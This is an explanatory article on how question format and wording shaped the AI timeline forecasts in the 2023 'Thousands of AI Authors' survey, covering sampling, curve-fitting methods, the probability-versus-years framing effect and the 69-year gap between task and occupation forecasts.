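# How question format and wording changed the AI timelines in the 2023 "Thousands of AI Authors" survey

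## How the survey asked for dates and turned the answers into a forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. In October 2023, a team from AI Impacts (a research group in Berkeley) and the universities of Bonn and Oxford surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about their timelines. The dates depended heavily on how the team asked the question. Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task 34 years away, while those who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. The forecast was also much later when the question was about all occupations (2116) than when it was about all tasks (2047).

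A shift like this is a framing effect if people answer the same question differently depending on how it is asked. Whether both contrasts qualify is debatable, since some people may take "all tasks" and "all occupations" to mean different things.

### Who answered

The 2023 survey was the third Expert Survey on Progress in AI, after rounds in 2016 and 2022 with almost the same questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compiled a list of the roughly 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each respondent could claim $50 or send an equivalent sum to charity.

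A response rate of 15% is within the usual range for a survey of this size, but the people who answered may think differently from those who did not. The team tried to limit this by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The team also looked up public details for 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the base rate, though citation counts had no significant effect on the dates people gave for machines mastering all tasks. Region did have a significant effect on those dates. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia answered a little less often than others (84% of the base rate) and expected that milestone 11 years earlier, so a perfectly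 representative sample would probably have produced slightly earlier dates.

No respondent saw every question. At each stage the survey software randomly chose which question, or which version of a question, each person saw, and most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Groups that answered different versions of a question therefore differ only by chance in their underlying views. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is the questions or what came with them.

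### Two milestones and two answer formats

One group of respondents, 1,714 after the team removed unusable answers, gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group, of 774, gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so machines that met the definition would count even if nobody used them.

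The two groups saw their questions in somewhat different contexts. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The FAOL group first gave dates for the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then for an occupation of their own choosing that they expected to be among the last automated.

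Respondents answered in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, they estimated in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the milestone had been reached. In the fixed-years format, they estimated the chance that the milestone would be reached by each of three future dates, which were 10, 20 and 50 years away for most milestones. For HLMI, the last date was 40 years away because of a mistake in an earlier round that the team kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.

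The software assigned half of the respondents to each format, again at random, and each respondent kept the same format throughout the survey to avoid confusion. The published breakdown for HLMI lists 875 usable answers in the fixed-probabilities format and 837 in the fixed-years format, for a total of 1,712, two fewer than the headline count.

### From three answers to one date

In either format, an answer consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. For example, a respondent might give a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. These are three points on a cumulative distribution, the curve that shows the probability that the milestone has been reached by each year. Three points don't determine the rest of the curve, either between them or beyond them. The team had to fill in the rest for each person because the two formats give different points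 on the curve, and combining them requires full curves.

The team first cleaned the data, dropping 555 of the 17,793 answers about milestones because the probabilities fell over time (which is logically impossible), 568 because they were incomplete, and smaller numbers for other faults. When a respondent had typed a calendar year instead of a number of years, the team converted it, so 2033 became 10. They entered "never" as 100,000,000 years.

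The rest takes two steps, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the survey's own web page, explains: fit a gamma curve to each response, then average the curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. It gives the probability that the milestone has arrived within t years as

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ,

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 1. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape governs how slowly it gets going. The fitting rule appears in a re-analysis that AI Impacts published in December 2024, Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). For each respondent, the program looks for the k and θ that make the mean squared difference between the stated and the fitted probabilities as small as possible.

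For the respondent above, a curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of about 16.9 years fits the answers well. It reaches 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53, so the only noticeable error is that it reaches 90% three years late. The team measures error in probability rather than years, and by that measure the error is small, since the curve gives 88% at 50 years and the respondent said 90%.

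For each future year, the team averaged the fitted probabilities of all respondents. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) state in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the two formats carry equal weight in this average. Suppose one respondent's curve reaches 50% after 20 years, and a second respondent's curve has the same shape but rises five times more slowly, reaching 50% after 100 years. The average of the two curves crosses 50% after about 40 years, well before the midpoint of 60, because the faster curve has nearly finished rising by then and contributes most of the probability.

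The aggregate forecast is the average of all the respondents' curves, and its 50% year is the year in which that average crosses 50%. A date such as 2047 is a 50% year.

### How much the method matters

Adamczewski re-ran the analysis of the 2023 data with different choices at each step. The gamma curve looks like the weakest choice. It has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but generally not three. Most of the fits were acceptable, but for more than 15% of the responses they were extremely poor. When the curve cannot match all three points, minimizing the squared error tends to match two and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1.

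Adamczewski tried fitting the curves with log loss, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, and this removed the worst of these failures. Adamczewski also tried other families of curves, including one that always passes through all three points. None of these changes moved the aggregate forecast much. Adamczewski does not claim to fully understand why, but suggests that most of the gamma fits were already good enough. The criticism of the gamma curve is therefore fair for individual respondents, but it gives little reason to distrust the aggregate forecast.

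Taking the median instead of the mean has a much larger effect. The median curve shows the middle value of all respondents' probabilities for each year. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, it starts below the mean curve and ends above it, so it is steeper and gives a more confident forecast.

The mean and median differ because the answers are lopsided. In the fixed-years format, the median answer for the chance of FAOL within 50 years was 10%, but the mean was 25%, because a minority gave much higher numbers (the 85th percentile was 60%). The fitted FAOL curves have the same skew in an extreme form for 2040 and 2060, when a large majority of the probabilities are close to zero and a tail of high ones pulls the mean up. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities form two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. The mean falls between the peaks, where there are few respondents, while the median moves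 quickly from the low peak to the high one once most probabilities are high. By 2500, most respondents are nearly certain of FAOL, but the rest keep the mean down. With the original method, the averaged FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843.

The HLMI answers lean the same way, but less strongly. The median answer for the chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30% and the mean was 35%, and the fitted curves don't split into two clear groups at any point.

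Because the mean and median curves cross, the choice between them matters most at the two ends, where it changes how soon the forecast reaches a 10% or 20% chance and how long it takes to approach certainty. It matters much less for the 50% years. Adamczewski notes that the median, together with the more flexible curves, gives 50% years for HLMI and FAOL very similar to the published ones. Averaging therefore did not create the long gap between 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

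It is harder to say whether the median or the mean is the right method. Adamczewski prefers the median but reports "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He chose it largely for convenience because, unlike the mean, it gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or over years. A mean over years is useless here because a few enormous answers determine the result. In the fixed-probabilities format, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Three answers of "never" among roughly 380 are enough to produce a mean that large.

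Averaging the probabilities avoids this problem, but the result barely reflects differences between very small chances. Forecasts of 1% and 10% average to 5.5%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% average to 5.05%, even though the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second pair. Some statisticians would instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% and 1.0% for the same two pairs. But that method fails when respondents answer 0% or 100%, as many did. The mean of probabilities is therefore a reasonable choice here, though the middle of the resulting curve is more reliable than its ends.

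### The headline dates

Under the team's method, the aggregate forecast for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The forecast for FAOL reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, although Adamczewski's code produces a 50% year of 2110 with the same settings. In the 2022 survey, the 50% years were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL, so they moved 13 and 48 years earlier in little more than a year.

The year 2047 is the midpoint of the averaged curve and need not match any particular researcher's answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls it a "median estimate", which a reader could mistake for the middle respondent's answer.

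The confidence band is also easy to misread. Grace and colleagues plot a thin 95% band around the aggregate forecast. It describes uncertainty about the average, or roughly how far the curve might move if the team drew another sample of the same size from the same population. With 1,714 answers on HLMI, the curve would not move far. The band is thinner for 2023 than for 2022, which they attribute to the larger sample, not to researchers' expectations converging.

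In a post announcing the results, AI Impacts wrote that individual respondents "disagreed a lot". Adamczewski shows that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot. In the fixed-years format, the chance respondents gave of HLMI within 40 years ranged from 10% at the 15th percentile to 95% at the 85th.

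## Asking for probabilities or asking for years: the randomized comparison

Respondents were randomly assigned to one of two answer formats for the same milestone, so comparing the formats amounts to a controlled experiment. In the nearly identical 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022) asked one group "How many years until you expect" a given probability of HLMI existing, and the other group "How likely is it that HLMI exists" at a given date. A respondent with a settled forecast would give points on the same curve in either format, so the two groups' aggregate forecasts should differ only by chance.

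Grace and colleagues report that the aggregate forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years format and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format. The difference in format probably caused this gap.

Random assignment keeps the two groups comparable only if data cleaning did not remove different kinds of people from each. One cleaning rule applied only to the fixed-years format, but the remaining groups differ in size by about 4%, so cleaning is unlikely to have doubled a forecast.

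The effect also appeared in both earlier rounds. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that the 50% year for HLMI was 29 years away for people who named years and 46 years away for people who gave probabilities. For 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) estimated the effect with a regression that also accounted for region, gender, citations and seniority. People who named years gave 50% years about 29% sooner (p = 0.044). That result is only just significant by the usual standard, but the team saw format effects in all its prediction questions that year and in its pilot studies. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) notes that workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, showed the same pattern on most of the questions in early testing, so the effect is not limited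 to AI researchers.

### The raw answers

Adamczewski tabulates the 2023 answers as respondents typed them, before any curve fitting. These are the medians:

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: chance by each date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

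Respondents asked for years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%. This difference appears in the raw answers, so the gamma curves did not create the effect.

The median answers reach a 50% chance of HLMI at 20 years in the fixed-probabilities format and 40 years in the fixed-years format, whereas the published aggregates reach it at 17 and 34. The aggregates are earlier because they average probabilities, and the answers are skewed. In the fixed-years format, the mean chance of HLMI was 35% at 20 years and 55% at 40, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% at about 35 years, close to the published 34. Averaging has the same effect in the fixed-probabilities format. It shortens both figures by 15%, so the fixed-years figure is still twice the fixed-probabilities one.

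That ratio also roughly fits the fixed-years answers at other dates. People who saw dates answered roughly as if each date were half as far away. The example curve in the previous section, with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years, was fitted to answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, which are also the median HLMI answers in the fixed-probabilities format. It gives a 24% chance at 10 years, 50% at 20 and 81% at 40, while the fixed-years medians are 10%, 30% and 50%. Doubling the scale to 33.8 years makes the curve take twice as long to reach every probability, which lowers the three chances to 10%, 24% and 50%. These match the fixed-years medians except at 20 years, where the curve is six points too low.

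The doubling also holds among more skeptical respondents. The 85th percentile answer for a 10% chance of HLMI was 20 years when the survey asked for years, while the 15th percentile answer for 40 years was 10% when it asked for probabilities. Among the most optimistic respondents, the time to a 50% chance shifts less, from about 7 years to 10.

The format did not double the dates for FAOL. People who named years put a 10% chance at 40 years, and people who gave probabilities reached 10% at 50 years, only 25% later. If the format had doubled the FAOL dates too, the chance at 50 years would have been below 1%. It is hard to tell from the medians how far the format moves the 50% year for FAOL, because the last date people were asked to give a probability for was 50 years away, and the median answer was still 10%.

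The effect also appears for milestones expected much sooner, such as Adamczewski's example, the job of retail salesperson. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer for 2043 was 50%. Among people who named years, 2043 was the 85th percentile answer for a 50% chance, so most of them expected it sooner. The gap is even wider for a 90% chance. People who gave probabilities had a median answer of 90% for 2073, while even the 85th percentile answer among people who named years was earlier than that.

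### Possible causes

Some respondents may have misread the fixed-years question and divided 100% among the three dates. To catch this mistake, the team dropped 117 answers, from 67 people, in which the probabilities added up to 100 and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. But someone who wrote 20%, 30% and 50% every time would have passed the check, and their answer would have counted as a 50% chance within 40 years when they meant near certainty. This error makes forecasts later, so it could help explain why the fixed-years format produced later forecasts. However, the 67 people are only about 5% of those assigned to the format, and probably several times as many would have had to pass the check undetected to lower the median for 20 years from 50% to 30%.

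Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number that the question supplies, should have made the FAOL forecasts earlier in the group asked for probabilities. That group saw dates 10, 20 and 50 years away, all sooner than the 70 years that the other group gave for a 50% chance, yet its forecast was later. For HLMI, the middle date was 20 years away, the same as the other group's median, so anchoring to it would have changed little.

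People might instead anchor on their own first answer. One version of the HLMI question starts with the 10% chance, and the other starts with the 10-year date. Someone who starts with "5 years" and adjusts too little will name early years for 50% and 90%, while someone who starts with "10%" and adjusts too little will give low probabilities for 20 and 40 years. Together, these errors would produce the observed gap. Testing this would require asking some people in the reverse order or with different dates, but everyone in the fixed-years group saw the same three dates for HLMI.

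Rounding explains little of the HLMI result. Fewer than 15% of respondents gave 0% for HLMI within 20 years, so changing all those zeros to 1% would raise the mean by less than 0.2 percentage points. Zeros matter more for FAOL, where at least half of the respondents gave 0% for 10 years and at least 15% gave 0% even for 50. When a respondent answers 0% all three times, any curve that starts to rise late enough fits those answers perfectly, so the fitting program, rather than the respondent, determines that person's 50% year.

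The wording may also affect answers through what it presupposes. Asking how many years until there is a 90% chance of HLMI assumes that the chance will get that high. A skeptic can reject that premise by typing "never", but hardly anyone did. The mean answer for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years, which is what four "never" answers among 875 would produce, given that the team entered "never" as 100 million years. The mean for a 50% chance is too low for even one such answer. A skeptic who is given fixed dates can express the same doubt with a low percentage, without naming a year. This explanation fits the direction of the effect, but no question in the survey isolates it.

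### Experiments on questions with known answers

Psychologists have studied a related difference for decades, mostly with questions whose answers they could check. When people are asked for a range that they are, say, 90% sure contains the answer, they usually make it too narrow. Haran, in a dissertation on this bias, cites a typical result in which 90% ranges contain the right answer about half the time. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found substantial overconfidence in such ranges, including ranges for dates such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. People who chose between two possible answers were much less overconfident.

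In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003), twenty students produced ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 ranges at each of three levels of certainty (50%, 75% and 100%). Twenty other students saw the same ranges and stated the probability that each contained the true figure. The second group was far less overconfident, as the team's theory predicted. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments in which having people judge ranges instead of producing them "almost abolished" overconfidence.

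The theory is that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative. Someone estimating the population of Burma might think of four other Asian countries. The share of those four with populations in a given range is a roughly unbiased estimate of the probability that Burma's population is in that range. But the populations of four countries usually vary less than those of all Asian countries do, and they may be unusually large or small as a group, so a 50% range built from them would contain the true figure only about 34% of the time.

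Answering in the fixed-probabilities format resembles naming a range, while answering in the fixed-years format resembles judging a given range. This suggests that people who name years will put their 10% and 90% years too close together. The resemblance alone is no reason to expect an earlier 50% year, because a range can narrow without its midpoint moving.

The answers about truck drivers in the 2016 survey look like this kind of narrowing. Both formats put a 50% chance of automation at 10 years, but at 20 years the chance was 90% for people who named years and 75% for people who gave probabilities. The 2023 HLMI answers don't fit this pattern, because narrowing alone would make the 10% year later for people who named years, and it was earlier, at 5 years instead of 10. Overconfidence may add to the effect at the 90% end, but something else must be shifting the whole HLMI forecast.

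*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas et al., 2008) compares the two approaches more directly. In one method, participants adjusted the value of an uncertain quantity to match a fixed probability shown on a wheel. In the other, they worked out the probability of a fixed value, as in the fixed-years format. Fixing the value was slightly but consistently better. It gave more accurate and precise estimates with fewer contradictions, and it took a little less time. Most participants also preferred it.

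It is unclear how much of this carries over to dates decades away. The bias extends beyond trivia, since *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* cites several studies that found it in forecasts of real quantities. But a student estimating Burma's population can draw on neighboring countries, and there are no earlier cases of machines taking over every task to draw on. Participants in Abbas and colleagues' experiment also compared each quantity with a wheel, whereas the survey's respondents typed numbers into boxes. The experiments give a modest reason to trust the spread of the fixed-years answers more, but much less reason to think that 34 years is closer to the truth than 17.

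Grace and colleagues wrote in the 2018 paper that the forecasting literature offered "no clear guidance" on which format is more accurate, and in the 2024 preprint they still "do not know". They therefore give the two formats equal weight, which is a reasonable default but has a large effect on the published date. The 50% year for HLMI would be 2040 using only the fixed-probabilities answers and 2057 using only the fixed-years answers, and a different weighting could have produced any year in between.

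## Asking about all tasks or about all occupations: the 69-year gap and its possible causes

The answer format moved the 50% year for HLMI by 17 years. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks made a much larger difference, and it did so in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues give these dates:

| Survey | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year | Gap | HLMI, 10% year | FAOL, 10% year | Gap |
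|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2025 | 2036 | 11 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |

(An appendix to the same paper has 2138 instead of 2136 for 2016.)

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is 69 years at 50% probability, but its size depends on the probability chosen. When Adamczewski re-ran the original method on the 2023 data, the HLMI forecast reached 20% in 2031 and the FAOL forecast in 2051, a gap of 20 years. They reached 80% in 2110 and 2843, a gap of 733 years.

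The gap appears within each answer format, so mixing the formats did not create it. Among people who gave probabilities, for example, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, compared with 2% for FAOL.

### Do the two forecasts contradict each other?

If an occupation is a complex task, or a bundle of tasks, then machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation better and more cheaply. HLMI would then imply FAOL, and for any year t

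P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

FAOL could come before HLMI, since some tasks belong to no occupation, but it could not come after. The forecasts nevertheless put FAOL later at every level in the table.

The wording of the FAOL question supports this reading, because its definition of FAOL calls an occupation's work "the task" and so treats an occupation as a task. The definition also requires only that people could build the machines, which is a slightly lower bar than requiring machines that can already do the work. The survey's designers apparently saw the two questions as different ways of getting the same answer, since the block of questions about occupations is titled "HLMI via jobs" in the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

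The opposing view is that a job is more than its tasks. A hospital manager schedules staff and approves budgets, which most people would call tasks, but also has to notice problems that nobody has described yet and decide which matter. Someone who thinks of a task as a well-specified piece of work might expect machines to master every task long before they could run the hospital. That person can consistently give a later date for FAOL than for HLMI, because on this view HLMI does not imply FAOL. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable".

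Even if HLMI does imply FAOL, no respondent contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. But the software assigned people to the groups at random, so if every researcher would have given FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI, the group averages would have come out in that order too, apart from chance. At least some researchers would therefore probably have given FAOL a lower probability than HLMI if they had been asked each question separately. It is unknown whether they would stand by those answers after seeing the questions side by side.

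### A less clean experiment

The questions about tasks and occupations differed in several ways, unlike those used to compare answer formats, which differed in little besides the format. Random assignment shows that something in the FAOL questions led to later dates, but it doesn't show which part.

The name "full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds more like an economic event than "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) does. The context also differed: only the HLMI group was asked to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and only the FAOL group had already estimated when particular jobs would become automatable.

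In the 2022 questionnaire, the HLMI question came directly after the introduction, and questions about narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or winning a mathematics competition, came only in the fifth of seven parts. AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023, so respondents asked about HLMI that year may have estimated dates for four narrow tasks first. If these easier examples made HLMI seem closer, the new order could have widened the gap in 2023. It cannot explain the gap in 2022, which was the largest in the three rounds.

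### Expected disruption

Respondents who expected a war or another catastrophe to interrupt science would have had reason to give later dates for FAOL than for HLMI. A short calculation shows how likely they would have to think such an interruption was.

Suppose that without disruption FAOL is at least as likely as HLMI. The HLMI forecast reaches 50% in 2047, so without disruption FAOL would be at least 50% likely by 2051. Call the chance of a major disruption by then d. Even if FAOL could never follow a disruption,

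P(FAOL by 2051) ≥ 0.5 × (1 − d).

The actual FAOL forecast for 2051 is 20%, so 1 − d can be at most 40%, and d must be at least 60%. If FAOL could still arrive by 2051 despite a disruption, d would have to be even higher.

The disruption would also have to be temporary. If it ended progress permanently, the probability of FAOL could never exceed 40%, with 20% by 2051 and at most another 20% from futures where no disruption had happened by then. But the FAOL forecast later exceeds 50%.

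Disruption is an even harder explanation to fit to the short-term answers. Among people who gave probabilities, the mean chance within 10 years was 18% for HLMI and 6% for FAOL. Disruption alone could account for that difference only if its chance within the decade were about two in three. The survey did not ask about disruption in general, but it did ask for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power within 100 years, and the mean answer for this extreme form was 14%. Some respondents may have had disruption in mind, but it is very unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

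### Adoption and physical work

The preprint also suggests that people answering the FAOL question thought about when employers would actually replace workers, or that they counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. Both ideas draw on AI Impacts' experience of testing the questions, when it had respondents take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. The 2025 journal version omits both ideas.

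The 2022 questionnaire told the FAOL group at the start to "think feasibility, not adoption", and reminded them when it asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Anyone who still had adoption in mind was overlooking an instruction they had seen twice. The same people also gave early dates for some jobs. The 2023 forecast for truck drivers reaches 50% after about 12 years, which leaves companies little time to replace their fleets.

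This doesn't rule out adoption as a cause, because the phrase "full automation of labor" (FAOL) appeared only after the questions about particular jobs. Respondents may have thought about feasibility until they read that phrase, and about adoption afterwards. The survey data could help test this, since each person in the FAOL group gave dates for both FAOL and an occupation they expected to be automated late. If the phrase made them think about adoption, many of them should have put FAOL decades after the occupation they had just chosen.

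Physical work looks like a weaker explanation, because respondents did not generally treat it as the last obstacle. They gave machines a 50% chance of installing the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, seven years sooner than HLMI. Among the four occupations, which included surgeon, AI researcher had the latest 50% year. Grace and colleagues also sorted the occupations that people had named as among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical work was the largest category, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Health care came third with 56, and some of those jobs depend on skilled hands, but neither construction nor repair work was among the top five. If people in the HLMI group left out physical tasks, including them would probably not have made their dates much later.

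### Narrow readings of "task"

There is better evidence that people think of tasks as smaller than jobs. The 2023 survey asked when AI could take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, carry out a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The 50% point was 19 years away, compared with more than 27 years for the occupation of AI researcher, even though such papers are a large part of what AI researchers produce.

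However, the standards differed. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, while an occupation counted only if machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. This may explain some of the difference between the forecasts for the paper and the job. HLMI and FAOL both use the stricter standard, so a difference in standards cannot explain the gap between them.

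Answers to another survey question limit how much of the gap a narrow reading can explain. Respondents were asked to assume that HLMI exists and to estimate the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" soon afterwards. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Such machines would more than satisfy the definition of FAOL, so the typical respondent to this question, who had read the HLMI definition, thought FAOL was more likely than not within thirty years of HLMI.

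Adding a delay of that length to the HLMI forecast gives a 50% chance of such machines by around 2090. This is a rough calculation, because it treats the median answers as a single forecast and relies on a guess about how the chance grows between and beyond the two dates. FAOL is easier to reach, so it should come before them. A real difference between mastering tasks and mastering jobs might therefore explain up to about 40 of the 69 years, but respondents' own answers don't support one large enough to explain the whole gap.

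Respondents' reports of progress in their own research areas give a third estimate, but it does not settle which of the two forecasts is the outlier. Respondents estimated how far their area had come towards human-level performance since they entered it. Extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gives a median of 19 years until the area gets there, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But the question was about "the tasks studied in this area", so anyone who reads "task" narrowly would have done so here as well.

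### The effect of concrete examples

The FAOL group had thought about particular jobs before they gave their dates, and research on probability judgments suggests that this may have affected their answers. According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and spelling out the ways something could happen tends to make it seem more probable. For example, people give a higher total probability to death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause than to death from "natural causes", although the two are the same.

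FAOL requires every job to be automatable. Someone who has just considered surgeons and AI researchers, and then searched for an even harder job, has several hard-to-automate jobs in mind. This should make it seem more likely that at least one job can't yet be automated, and so make FAOL seem further away. HLMI likewise requires every task to be automatable, but the HLMI group wasn't asked to look for the hardest one. If this explanation is right, the two groups could share the same beliefs and still give very different dates.

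Looking for a hard job also sets a minimum for the FAOL date. A person who gives a novelist's work a 50% chance of being automatable within 80 years can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this pattern. Among people who named years, the average 50% date for FAOL moved 38 years closer, after the team trimmed the most extreme answers. The date for the occupation people chose themselves moved 32 years closer, while the date for truck drivers hardly moved. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the chosen occupation runs from 5 to 59 years), but they suggest the date for FAOL moves with the date for the hardest job people can think of.

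That would be true to some extent even without the earlier questions, because a careful person would look for the hardest job anyway. We don't know how many people would do so unprompted, or how much later their dates become when they do. Even so, the effect of examples is a good candidate for explaining a large share of the gap. It would make the dates for occupations later than those for tasks, as observed. It was also present in both 2022 and 2023, and it doesn't assume that respondents ignored instructions or expected a catastrophe. A narrow reading of "task" could add to the effect, since an HLMI respondent who pictures small, well-defined tasks is also less likely to think of a hard case.

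### How much of 2116 is extrapolation

Part of the gap comes from how the curves were fitted. In the fixed-years format, the last date for FAOL was 50 years away, in 2073, and the mean chance by then was 25%. The 50% date for FAOL, 2116, is 43 years later. For the half or so of the FAOL group who were asked in this format, the curves after 2073 are entirely extrapolated. HLMI does not have this problem, because the mean answer in the same format had already passed 50% by the last date, 40 years away.

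The program has to extrapolate from the median answers for FAOL in this format, which were 0%, 2% and 10% for three dates, all before the 22nd century. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 94 years fits these answers almost perfectly, giving 0.5%, 2% and 10%. It reaches 50% after about 158 years, in 2181.

Every gamma curve also rises towards 100%, so the method assumes that everyone expects FAOL to happen eventually. Someone who believes there is only a 20% chance that it will ever happen could have given the same three answers. The program would still assign that person a 50% year, even though they don't have one.

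People in the fixed-probabilities format directly named a year for a 50% chance, and their median was 70 years away, in 2093. The long gap is therefore not just a product of curve fitting. But the 2116 estimate is much less precise than it looks. Some of its movement between surveys (28 years later in 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023) may reflect the method and the small early samples. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

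### A study that could separate the causes

The simplest way to find out what causes the gap is to vary the four differences between the questions independently, which would make 16 versions. Each version would ask about either all tasks or all occupations, use one of the two milestone names, and include or omit the assumption that science continues without disruption. Respondents would either estimate dates for several examples and a hardest case first or go straight to the main question. Half of the respondents would get each option.

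The 2023 survey had enough respondents for this. Its 2,488 usable answers on HLMI and FAOL would give about 155 people per version, and each difference could be tested on the full sample by comparing two groups of roughly 1,240. If the examples are responsible for the gap, the task and occupation questions should produce similar dates whenever the preceding questions match. The gap should remain with everything else equal if people see jobs as harder to automate than tasks.

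The design would need two additions to test the other explanations. The questions could state that tasks include physical work, which would show whether respondents had been leaving it out. The survey could also ask fixed-years respondents for the probability of the milestone within 100 years and of it ever happening, so that the 50% year would depend less on the shape of the fitted curve.

A separate group should answer both questions, in random order. Their first answers would be comparable with everyone else's, and their second answers would show whether they give closer dates once they notice the connection. Those who still put FAOL decades later could then name a job they think machines couldn't do even after mastering every task.

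## Combined estimates, other surveys and events since 2023

Without such a study, anyone who wants a single date from the survey has to decide what to do with two questions whose answers lie 69 years apart. Adamczewski treats the HLMI and FAOL answers as answers to one question, and his pooled estimate gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### One forecast from two questions

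More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so merging the answers directly would have given HLMI more weight. To weight the two questions equally, Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers, drawing from them at random and counting some more than once. He also replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones and took the median of the curves instead of the mean. The table compares his result with his re-run of the original method.

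| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Pooled estimate | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled estimate starts almost as late as the FAOL forecast but reaches 80% before either of the others. This is mainly because it uses the median, which makes a forecast steeper. Pooling alone could not have this effect, because the average of two curves always lies between them.

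The table shows roughly what pooling would give with the mean. In 2048 the HLMI forecast is about 50% and the FAOL forecast just under 20%, so the average would be about 35%. In 2110 the forecasts are 80% and 50%, so the average would be 65%. A straight line between those averages crosses 50% in 2079, and the real curve would probably cross somewhat earlier, because both forecasts flatten out with time. The pooled 50% year therefore depends little on the choice between mean and median, but the other two dates do depend on it. Adamczewski has "moderate" confidence that pooling is an improvement, well above his confidence in the median. Yet his shortest summary, that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103, takes both dates from the part of the forecast that depends on the median.

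He pooled the estimates because of how people use the survey. He checked the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the preprint. Seven gave a figure for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Seven articles are a small sample, but the pattern is lopsided enough to be a concern. A reader who sees only the HLMI figure of 2047 can't tell that the very similar FAOL question produced 2116.

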